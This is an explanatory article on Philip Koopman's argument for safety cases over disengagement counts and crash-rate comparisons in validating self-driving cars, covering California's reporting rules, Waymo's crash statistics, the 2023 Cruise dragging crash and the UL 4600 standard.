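# Philip Koopman's safety-case approach to validating self-driving cars

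## The problem of proving a self-driving car safe, and the disengagement count

Philip Koopman is an emeritus faculty member at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for almost 30 years. He is best known for arguing that developers cannot show a self-driving car is safe by adding up test miles or counting how often a human had to step in. He wants them to make a safety case instead, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. He was the main author of UL 4600, a US standard on what such an argument must address.

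Koopman's background is in engineering computers that control machinery. He was a US Navy submarine officer and then spent several years in industry, as he told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in his *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023). At Carnegie Mellon he worked on NavLab, a project whose car drove 2,800 miles to San Diego in 1995 with the driver's hands off the wheel 98% of the time. By his estimate, the industry has since spent perhaps $100 billion on the other 2%. His Carnegie Mellon University profile, *Philip Koopman*, lists his research on software robustness testing (feeding a program odd or invalid inputs to see what breaks it) and on run-time monitoring, in which one piece of software checks another for incorrect behaviour. He also co-founded Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company that works on the safety of autonomous systems. He first published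 much of his argument about self-driving cars on his blog, Safe Autonomy, and has since moved to a newsletter. His books include *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) and, for a wider audience, *Embodied AI Safety*.

### Why learned behaviour is hard to check

Car makers were checking safety-critical software long before anyone tried to sell a self-driving car. Engineers write down what the software must do, write code that does it, and test the code against those requirements. If the brakes must respond within a set fraction of a second, a reviewer can find the code responsible and a test can show whether it works. The method sometimes fails, but everyone involved knows what the software is supposed to do.

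A self-driving car learns to recognise pedestrians from examples, because nobody can write out, in terms a computer could follow, what every pedestrian looks like. Developers show a neural network many labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until its answers mostly match the labels. The examples are an incomplete substitute for a written requirement. A reviewer has no line of code to check against a requirement, and a high score on test images is evidence only about situations that resemble those images.

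Koopman gives an example of how a gap can go unnoticed. A team in the northeastern United States collects its data in cool weather, when people outdoors are not wearing shorts. The network learns to classify a brownish upright shape with a green mass on top as a bush or tree, so in summer it can mistake a person in shorts and a green shirt for one. Koopman calls a case like this a surprise, because the engineers did not know the requirement existed, and distinguishes it from an ordinary bug, where they knew what they wanted but built it incorrectly.

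Koopman told the House subcommittee that a self-driving car's AI handles situations its developers have trained it on well but struggles with surprises. His examples from real streets included driverless taxis that ran over fire hoses in use and dragged downed power lines along the road.

Developers narrow the problem by choosing an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend the car to work. Besides a geographic area, the domain covers the state of the lane markings, the local traffic rules, the kinds of vehicles on the road, and even whether the trees have leaves, since some cars locate themselves by comparing laser scans of their surroundings with a stored map. A car can still encounter conditions outside its domain. A developer might sensibly exclude snow for a car in Las Vegas, but it occasionally snows there, and the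 car then has to detect that it is outside its domain and do something safe.

While a self-driving system is being tested, a safety driver sits in the car, watches the system and takes over when needed. Developers and regulators have had three kinds of evidence for deciding whether removing that driver is justified. The first is the record of disengagements, the moments in road testing when the system hands over control or the safety driver takes it. The second is the crash record, which researchers compare with that of human drivers. The third is the safety case. Disengagements became the first public yardstick, mainly because one state required companies to report them.

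### What California counted

California introduced the disengagement-reporting requirement in 2014 and ended it with new rules in 2026. Each company with a testing permit had to report annually how many miles its cars had driven themselves on public roads. It also had to report each time the technology failed or the safety driver took over for safety reasons, with the location and circumstances. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), companies did not have to include private roads, other states, simulation, driver-assistance systems that need constant human supervision, or cars in service under a deployment permit.

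Companies also had a lot of freedom in what they wrote. Fortune (2017) found that early reports ranged from two pages to more than 34. Some listed the place and cause of each event, while others included little more than totals.

Journalists and investors divided the total miles by the total disengagements to get miles per disengagement. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, reported one disengagement per 11,017 miles for 2018, compared with one per 5,595 the year before. The figures below, for some of the companies that reported in early 2020, come from a longer list in The Robot Report.

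| Company | Miles, 2019 | Disengagements, 2019 | Miles per disengagement, 2018 | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 206 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1,454,137 | 110 | 11,017 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,040 | 68 | 5,205 | 12,221 |
| Zoox | 67,015 | 42 | 1,923 | 1,596 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 1.1 | 118 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | 141 | 100 | 95 |
| Toyota | 1,817 | 2,947 | 2.5 | 0.6 |

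Baidu's first place was based on only six disengagements in 108,300 miles. If disengagements occur at random and at a steady rate, that count is consistent with any true rate between roughly one per 8,000 miles and one per 49,000, a range that easily includes Waymo's and Cruise's rates. Baidu's miles per disengagement had also risen almost ninety-fold in a year, which is hard to attribute to software changes alone.

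People also cannot work out how safe a car is from its disengagement count alone. American drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, have about one fatality per 100 million miles, the figure Koopman gave the House subcommittee. Waymo's 2018 interval between disengagements was about 9,000 times shorter. Relating the two figures requires knowing what share of disengagements would have ended in a serious crash, and the published totals do not include that.

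### Koopman's argument

Koopman argued in 2020 that California and any other government collecting disengagement counts should stop, partly because the counts leave out how difficult the driving was and how readily the safety drivers took over. One company could circle an empty block at four in the morning in fine weather and learn nothing from those miles, while another tried to cross all 446 of Pittsburgh's bridges in a blizzard. A nervous safety driver will also take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. Disengagements might even rise at a company making excellent progress, because it had just started to drive in rain or had trained its drivers to step in sooner.

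Those problems alone would make the count a noisy measure, which engineers can work with. Koopman's more serious criticism is that publishing the count makes road testing more dangerous. Once the press ranks companies by their figures and the next round of funding may depend on a company's rank, a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt is at a disadvantage. Even if nobody orders drivers to be reckless, testing becomes more dangerous when they get used to letting the car carry on in borderline cases.

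The same pressure affects what a company reports afterwards. Some filtering is reasonable, since switching the system off to drive back to the garage is unrelated to safety. But suppose a company counts a safety driver's takeover only if a later simulation shows that the car would have hit something. This rule excludes a takeover where the car would have passed a pedestrian ten or twenty feet away, which seems fair. It also excludes one where the car would have missed the pedestrian by an inch, which Koopman thinks plainly ought to count.

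In his other example, a test car is about to run a red light late at night. The safety driver, who knows that management wants good figures, looks around, sees no cross traffic and does not intervene. The company records no disengagement, and its average improves.

Koopman offered both stories as hypotheticals, but something very like the second happened at Starsky Robotics, a startup developing self-driving trucks. According to an insider's account on HackerNoon, the company had a status board with miles per disengagement at the centre, and management made it known that investors cared about the figure. The figure improved for several weeks. Then the chief technology officer rode along in the truck and found that the system still had its faults. The safety driver had been leaving it on whenever no other traffic was at risk, believing that this helped the company. This single case, known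 only because the firm chose to disclose it, cannot show how common the practice was, but it does show that the incentive can influence a well-meaning driver without any instruction to cheat.

*Road Testing Safety Metrics (Metrics Episode 3)* (2020), from the same series, goes further and argues that the danger in testing comes from disengagements that should have happened but didn't. If a car does something hazardous ten times in 100,000 miles and an alert safety driver catches all ten, the company reports one disengagement per 10,000 miles. If a tired driver catches only eight, the company reports one per 12,500 miles, which looks better even though nobody acted on two of the hazards.

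The piece proposes that companies also measure how well the safety driver performs. They would check whether the driver stays attentive over a two-hour shift, since decades of data suggest that people supervising automation may need shifts as short as 30 minutes. They would also check whether a driver who swerved into the next lane had looked at the blind spot first or was lucky that it was clear. Companies should count near misses and broken traffic rules, including running a stop sign when nobody is there, and publish at least the summary figures. These measures are harder to collect than disengagements, and companies under the same competitive pressure could skew them too, since someone has to decide what counts as a near miss. But letting the car run a red light would worsen a company's score on these measures, whereas it improved the score under California's count.

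### The companies' objections, and what the count was good for

By early 2020 the companies with the best disengagement figures were criticizing the measure too. Lienert and Vengattil (2020), in *Waymo joins backlash against California self-driving data requirement*, reported for Reuters on 26 February that Waymo and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise were leading the opposition. The state's data had again put them ahead of their main rivals that same day. Waymo said that the figures should not be used to "compare performance, or judge readiness or competency", that its California driving was mainly engineering development, and that the testing that mattered for its passenger service took place in Phoenix. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief technology officer, had written in January that it was a myth that disengagements meaningfully signal readiness for commercial deployment. Aurora's chief executive,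 Urmson (2020), also called the use of these statistics as a measuring stick "misguided" in *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*.

Waymo and Cruise had no unflattering figure to explain away, as Aurora did, so their objection is easier to take at face value. But it differed from Koopman's. They said the number misrepresented their technology, and they wanted people to look at simulation and internal data, which outsiders could not check. Koopman was worried about the people sharing the road with a test car, and he wanted companies to publish more. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, said in Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) that some of the industry's objections were valid but others "come across as disingenuous", since the companies were not adequately explaining the circumstances of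 each event.

McPherson's remark points to the best argument for the count, which is that the American public had no other standardised measure of the technology, according to Claims Journal. Most states asked companies for almost nothing, and Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, judged that the safety reports companies volunteered to the federal government were usually little more than marketing. Dropping the count, bad as it was, without replacing it would have left people with only what the companies chose to tell them.

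A second defence of the disengagement count is that one company's trend is informative even if comparisons between companies are not. Waymo took this view when it announced its 2018 figure, writing that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later it said that it expected its numbers to fluctuate with release timing, geography and other factors unrelated to engineering, and that this ruled out comparisons over time. The later position is sounder for an outsider, who cannot tell whether a lower rate comes from a better car or an easier route.

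The trend argument holds up better inside a company, because the engineers know what changed. The Starsky account says that miles per disengagement might help to compare two versions of the software on similar runs. Aurora learned more from individual disengagements than from the average. Urmson (2020), in *Defining Progress in 2020*, described two kinds. In a "reactionary" disengagement, the safety driver steps in because the car is doing something that looks unsafe or simply bad, and engineers turn the episode into a simulated test for later versions to pass. In a "policy" disengagement, the driver follows a rule to take over before a manoeuvre that the car has not yet learned. Aurora's drivers once did this before every left turn across oncoming traffic, and stopped once the car could make the turn. A company with many such rules will average few miles per disengagement, even though it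 may be testing very carefully.

That makes even the bottom of the table hard to interpret. A car whose driver takes over every mile is presumably not ready to go without one, whatever the reason for the takeovers. But a car that averages 13,000 miles between takeovers may drive very well, may have been tested on easy roads, or may have a driver who is slow to intervene, and we can't tell which from the average.

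Companies were still being ranked by their disengagement figures after the criticism. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go...*, the campaign group Consumer Watchdog compared Nuro's result for 2025 with nearly 20,000 miles for Waymo and 60,000 for Zoox. By then Waymo was running a large commercial service in California under a deployment permit, which the reporting rule did not cover. Those cars carry passengers without a safety driver, so there are no driver interventions to count.

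## Does a better crash record than human drivers' show that a car is safe enough?

Researchers can compare driverless cars' crashes with those of people driving in the same cities. Waymo does very well on this comparison, and many people in road safety consider that nearly conclusive evidence that its cars are safe enough. Koopman agrees that a robotaxi should crash no more often than human drivers do, but he thinks the crash record proves less than Waymo's supporters claim, and that even a complete record would leave out important parts of safety.

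### The case for yes

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024.

Deciding what to count was difficult because federal rules made robotaxi companies report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot, while human drivers don't report roughly half their crashes to the police. The researchers removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records, which left 977 separate incidents. They then dropped those that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or had a person driving, which left 736. They read the description of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the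 car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver.

The figures for human drivers came from police-reported crashes and federal mileage estimates for the same urban areas, excluding freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet drive on them.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
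|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin is the exception. IIHS's summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), puts the difference there at 4% and notes the small sample. There were two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had.

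Teoh and colleagues admit that reading 736 accounts and guessing who would have called the police is subjective, but they counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The gap is still 67% if we weight the human rates by where Waymo drove, so mixing cities does not explain the overall figure.

Waymo's own figures cover far more driving, with 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. Over that distance, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, which is about three of these more serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The company did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the government, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the work.

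If those figures are right, keeping the cars off the road leads to injuries they could have prevented. Waymo (2026) estimated in June that its fleet was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days. The company also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin spent weeks studying an earlier release of the data, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025) presented the results as a reason to treat robotaxis as a public-health breakthrough.

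Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect robotaxis to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reported that he wants the public to judge the cars by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

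Koopman's statistical objection concerns deaths, which are so rare per mile that even a large fleet takes years to produce a useful count.

Suppose deaths occur independently at a steady rate of r per mile. The chance of driving m miles without one is then e^(−rm). To be 95% confident of beating the human rate, a developer needs so many death-free miles that a fleet no better than human drivers would have had only a 5% chance of managing it. Setting e^(−rm) equal to 0.05 gives:

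m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation for RAND in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got about 275 million miles. Koopman thinks the comparison should exclude drunk drivers. He estimates that unimpaired drivers have about one death per 200 million miles, which raises the requirement to about 600 million miles.

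Waymo's total in June was almost exactly RAND's figure. But the formula assumes no deaths, and Waymo's driverless cars have been in at least three fatal crashes:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, according to an unofficial log, Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
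- In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and fled, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025).
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, police said in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

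According to these accounts, another driver started each of these crashes. The crashes still belong in the comparison because the human figures also include crashes that the other party caused.

The first two fall within the 271.3 million miles. With two deaths, the required distance at RAND's rate rises from 275 million miles to about 580 million. At Koopman's stricter rate, it rises to about 1.26 billion. When Waymo had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, a reader of the magazine The Argument calculated an uncertainty range of one per 17.5 million miles to one per 529 million. The same method applied to the June total gives a range of one per 38 million to one per 1.1 billion. The average for American drivers, about one death per 92 million miles, is well inside that range.

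The national rate is a poor match for a city robotaxi, however, and the comparison makes Waymo look worse. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national figure spreads that death over the miles of both cars, whereas if one of the cars is a Waymo, the whole death is counted against Waymo's miles. Teoh and colleagues instead counted vehicles involved in fatal crashes, for both human drivers and Waymo. On city streets, excluding freeways, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, or about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over the distance Waymo covered, compared with Waymo's two. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 6% chance of having two or fewer. That result is encouraging but just short of the usual 95% standard, and if the count missed one fatal crash involving a Waymo,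 the chance would rise to about 15%.

Waymo probably has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but nobody has yet shown this with confidence. Waymo explains on its data page that it does not report deaths separately because its cars have driven too few miles. Koopman agrees that no company has driven enough.

All these calculations use road miles as the only evidence of safety. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues instead calculate how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from design reviews, simulation and other tests. They make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that earlier confidence.

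Suppose engineers are 90% sure before road testing that a car's fatality rate is at most a tenth of RAND's human rate. Suppose they also assume, pessimistically, that if they are wrong, the car is very slightly worse than a human driver. They would then need about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car has a lower fatality rate than human drivers. If they start out only 50% sure, they would need about 300 million, more than RAND's method requires. Road miles can therefore be very useful to a developer with good prior evidence, but someone has to justify the 90%, and a death on the road would count heavily against it.

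### What the record leaves out

Even a conclusive crash record covers only past driving. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman points out that any software update, new sensor or new city can make the record less useful for predicting future safety. Waymo combines all its software versions in its statistics, as researchers commonly do with other safety technology, and uses a separate internal process to approve each release.

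How soon a flawed update would show up in the crash figures depends on the kind of crash it causes. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, so a badly flawed update would soon be noticed, although only after it had hurt people. At that mileage, human drivers would have a fatal crash only about once every three months, so a flaw that caused rare but deadly crashes could go unnoticed for much longer.

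Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo hasn't driven yet, or to other companies. Waymo's results in Atlanta are reassuring, with 87% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles. But none of the cities in its data gets much snow, and its published comparison still covers only surface streets.

Koopman also objects to comparing robotaxis with the average human driver. A robotaxi is a new car with airbags, stability control and automatic braking, while the human average includes teenagers, drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. This is presumably what the headline of Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) refers to. Waymo can partly answer this objection. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, it had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than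 drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles those drivers drive.

The choice of benchmark changes the size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. The IIHS study puts the human rate in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. The institute used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo gave more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most and adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's crash rate is lower than the human rate on both benchmarks, by about 76% on the institute's figures and 90% on its own.

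His objection about blame applies more to how companies talk about crashes than to these two analyses, which count every crash regardless of fault. Waymo's cars were probably not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Koopman doesn't think that excuses Waymo, because a robotaxi can sometimes prevent a crash that is another driver's fault. For example, another driver might run a red light, and the robotaxi might detect this in time to stop but keep going. He wants investigators to ask whether a skilled, defensive driver would have avoided each crash.

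Crash records also leave out dangerous events that involve no crash. In Dallas, an empty Waymo blocked emergency crews on their way to a fatal gas explosion at an apartment building, and a deputy constable had to get in and drive it away (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). San Francisco's fire department had earlier logged 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. A car that stops when its software can't handle a situation may lower its own risk of crashing while delaying an ambulance, and crash statistics would reflect only the lower crash risk.

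### What "safe enough" means

The industry mostly discusses two definitions of safety. The first, positive risk balance, means that a self-driving car causes no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, and the crash studies try to measure this. The second, absence of unreasonable risk, is used in the main car-safety standards. In practice, it means that manufacturers list the hazards they can identify and reduce each one to a tolerable level, and the regulator orders a recall if a specific dangerous defect appears later.

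Comparing a car's crash record with human drivers' and testing the car for unreasonable risk can each miss problems that the other reveals. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The cars pass the test of unreasonable risk because they have no particular fault that a regulator could order a company to fix, but the roads are more dangerous than before.

In Koopman's best-known example, every car in the United States becomes autonomous tomorrow and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every one of the 10,000 is a child in a marked school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that had just run a red light. The cars satisfy positive risk balance, with a quarter as many deaths as before. Koopman expects that the public would hear about the 10,000 dead schoolchildren and not the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks they would be right to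 object. He calls this a risk hot spot, a set of incidents that share a feature, such as the type of victim or the type of error.

The example shows that positive risk balance is not enough by itself, but not that the two industry definitions together are inadequate, because cars that run red lights in school zones have the kind of defect that leads to a recall. Another of his examples is a stronger objection to them. In it, robotaxi passengers never die, but the cars triple the risk to pedestrians, who are mostly too poor to ride in them. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths of 2022 would give about 22,600, still far below 40,000 in total. There may be no single defect that would lead to a recall, and the people who bear the extra risk are not the ones who benefit.

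Waymo's record so far looks very different from this. The company reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have, and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. The IIHS study found no advantage for cyclists, but that finding rests on only three crashes. There is still reason to examine particular situations. NHTSA (2026), the federal road-safety regulator, opened a defect investigation after a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in January.

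In his 2022 book, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Koopman asks which human driver a robotaxi should have to be safer than, and whether fewer deaths overall would be acceptable if more pedestrians died. He and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, later turned these questions into a definition. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines an acceptable system as one that a safety case shows to meet all its safety constraints. A constraint is a limit that the people affected place on risk or on some other aspect of the system. A very good result on one constraint cannot make up for failing another.

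Koopman's current list has eight constraints, and crash rates are direct evidence on only some of them.

| Constraint | What it requires | Can crash rates show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars | Yes, given enough miles |
| Defensive driving | Avoiding crashes as well as a competent professional driver | Only with a review of each crash |
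| No risk transfer | No substantial added risk for any identifiable group of road users | Yes, if broken down by victim |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect that would justify a recall | Partly |
| Road rules | Obeying them unless circumstances justify an exception | No |
| Non-negligence | Nothing that could cost a human driver their licence | No |
| Industry standards | Conforming to those on safety and security | No |
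| Transport system risk | No added harm from extra traffic or from drawing people off public transport | No, this needs travel data |

The obvious objection is that rejecting cars that would save lives overall also leads to deaths. If a regulator banned the fleet in the school-zone example, 30,000 more people would die each year. Nobody could identify them, because nobody knows whom the cars would have saved, but their deaths would matter just as much. In his point about headlines, Koopman predicts how the public would react, but that reaction could be mistaken.

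Koopman's better answer is that the choice is rarely between a flawed fleet and none. The company could fix the red-light fault and save most of the children as well. But repairs take time, and in his example about 2,500 more people would die for each month the fleet was off the road. His rule that breaking even one constraint is unacceptable would still keep it off. Koopman concedes that meeting every constraint might at first save "not-quite-as-many lives", and expects developers to improve the total from there.

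The two sides disagree less about today's fleets than this suggests. Koopman doesn't ask for perfection, and he says that once cars do no worse than human drivers on average, nobody should hold them back to wait for a better average. He leaves open who sets the other constraints and how strict they should be, which matters a great deal when any one of them can stop a deployment. A reader commenting under Koopman's essay objected to the last constraint because some of the extra traffic would be trips that people could not otherwise make. The reader pointed out that a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways would also reduce crashes, but that hardly anyone would accept it.

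## Safety cases and the UL 4600 standard

A new self-driving car has no crash record, and several of Koopman's eight constraints cannot be checked even with a long one. A developer therefore needs other reasons to expect the car to be safe before removing the safety driver. A safety case sets out those reasons so that someone outside the team can check them.

A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a robotaxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in San Francisco without a safety driver. This claim is too broad to test directly, so the developer keeps breaking it into narrower claims until engineers can test or inspect each one. The narrowest claims need evidence, such as test results, design reviews or maintenance records. The argument is the reasoning for why the lower claims, if they are all true, are enough to establish the one above. If the evidence is ten thousand passed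 tests, the developer must also explain why those were the right tests and why ten thousand is enough.

The usual definition of a safety case limits the top claim to a specific application in a specific environment. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who keeps an autonomous system within those limits. In an ordinary car, the driver can refuse to set out in a blizzard or tell a passenger to put on a seat belt. A driverless car's safety case needs claims about misuse and leaving the operational design domain, because no driver is there to deal with either.

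### An example from the Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It started moving again a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

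The car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over. The aim of such a manoeuvre is a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a further crash. The car's body hid much of the woman from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person. The car stopped early because her body was obstructing a wheel and the software registered the wheel slip as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

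Suppose a safety case had included the claim "the car does not move while a person may be under it". The breakdown below illustrates that claim using facts from Koopman's analysis, and does not come from any company's safety case.

| Sub-claim | Evidence it would need | What happened in the Cruise crash |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects every collision that could leave a person underneath | Crash tests with dummies at many speeds and angles, including dummies thrown from another lane | It detected a collision but classified it as a side impact |
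| If the car loses track of a person nearby, it treats that person as possibly underneath | Tests in which a dummy disappears into the sensors' blind areas | It lost track of a pedestrian it had just recorded being hit |
| After such a collision, the car stays still until a remote assistant confirms that nobody is underneath | Software review, and tests with faulty sensors and a lost connection | It moved off after a twentieth of a second |
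| The remote assistant can tell whether anyone is there | Timed drills using the real cameras and the real video delay | Staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already moving |

The word "may" in the main claim makes any doubt a reason to stay still. The Cruise car could have satisfied a claim that covered only people it had detected, since its software had not identified anyone underneath.

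The argument has a gap even if there is good evidence for all four sub-claims. Separate software might be able to release the brakes, or a remote assistant might press the wrong button. The developer needs a further claim that nothing else can move the car, and a reviewer should look for omissions like this one.

The tests need examining too. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warned that a car can pass a test by luck, for example because its route planner happened to choose a path that missed the pedestrian. A car can also be fitted so closely to a fixed set of tests that it fails on slightly different ones.

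A stopped robotaxi can also cause harm by blocking traffic, and perhaps an ambulance. Cruise had been heavily criticised for this, and Koopman suspects the criticism may have encouraged a design that moved off quickly. He still thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified. A safety case would at least put the claim about clearing the road next to the claim about people under the car, so that someone had to decide which takes priority.

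A developer could have written the claim in the example without foreseeing the Nissan, although it is easier to write after the crash. The developer only needs to recognise that a person can end up under a car, which can happen in many ways. Cruise employees described parts of the actual scenario as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and a team that thought so beforehand might never have tested it.

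### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600 is largely a long list of things that developers might otherwise forget. Koopman and his colleagues at Edge Case Research drafted it with Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American product-safety organisation. A panel that included people from industry then revised it. UL (2020) announced the first edition on 1 April 2020. The third edition added self-driving trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It was still the current edition in June 2026.

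The standard requires a safety case and gives the developer lists of prompts for it. They cover risk analysis, the design process, testing, the software tools engineers use, data integrity, and how the car interacts with people who are not driving it. According to slides by Edge Case Research (2020), they also cover maintenance, roads, data networks, emergency responders and departures from the operational design domain.

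The prompts have four levels of obligation:

- **Mandatory:** every safety case must address the item.
- **Required:** the developer must address it unless it does not fit the product, and must explain any such exception.
- **Highly recommended:** the developer may leave it out but must give a reason.
- **Recommended:** the item is optional.

In Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Koopman said that people see how thick UL 4600 is and assume they have to do all of it. "We're trying to make sure you don't miss something that matters," he said.

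The developer assesses its own safety case against the standard, and then an independent assessor does the same. The assessor does not have to come from UL and can work for the developer if they are sufficiently independent of the team that built the car.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving and no maximum rate of deaths or injuries, and it does not require any particular technology. A developer can leave out laser sensors, for instance, if it can argue that the car is safe without them. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the standard's panel, told the same magazine that nobody can "pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it".

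### Checking the claims after launch

Some claims in a safety case will turn out to be false, so UL 4600 requires developers to use safety performance indicators to detect them. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument, the car or both.

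A measurement alone is not enough to show that a car is safe. If one camera misses 1% of pedestrians, whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those pedestrians the other sensors also miss. Some useful measurements do not concern safety at all. For example, smooth cornering makes passengers comfortable, but a jerky car may crash no more often than a smooth one.

Koopman's example of a rare event is a type of incident that the safety case allows once every 100 million kilometres. A single occurrence in one car doesn't disprove the claim, because it might be the one allowed, so the developer has to look at the whole fleet.

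Suppose the fleet has driven 10 million kilometres when the first incident happens. If the true rate matches the budget, the chance of at least one incident by then is about 10%, so the developer should investigate but can't conclude much. The chance of two or more is about 0.5%, so a second incident within those 10 million kilometres would be strong evidence that the claim is false.

Waiting for a second incident is unacceptable if the incident is a death, so developers also need indicators that give earlier warning. For the claim in the Cruise example, one indicator could be the number of times a car moves after a collision before a remote assistant has confirmed that moving is safe, with a threshold of zero. Another could be the share of minor bumps that the software misclassifies. Either might reveal the fault when a car has hit only a traffic cone.

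### When to deploy

Koopman and Michael Wagner, his co-founder at Edge Case Research, used these indicators in a rule for deciding when a car is ready. This decision is difficult because only driving at full scale can show with confidence that a car is safer than human drivers, but a developer shouldn't drive at full scale without good reason to think it is.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes a hypothetical developer that simulates 10 billion miles, using recordings from 100 million miles of real roads, and checks the simulation with 10 million miles of test driving. Even with this much testing, the developer can miss rare events. If an event happens once every 100 million miles on average, the chance that it is missing from the recordings is e^(−1), or about 37%.

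Missing one kind of event would hardly matter, but the recordings may miss many. If there were 1,000 kinds of event, each that rare, the recordings would miss about 370 of them. Each car would very seldom meet one of the missing kinds, but the fleet would meet one about every 270,000 miles. Some, but not all, of these events would be harmless.

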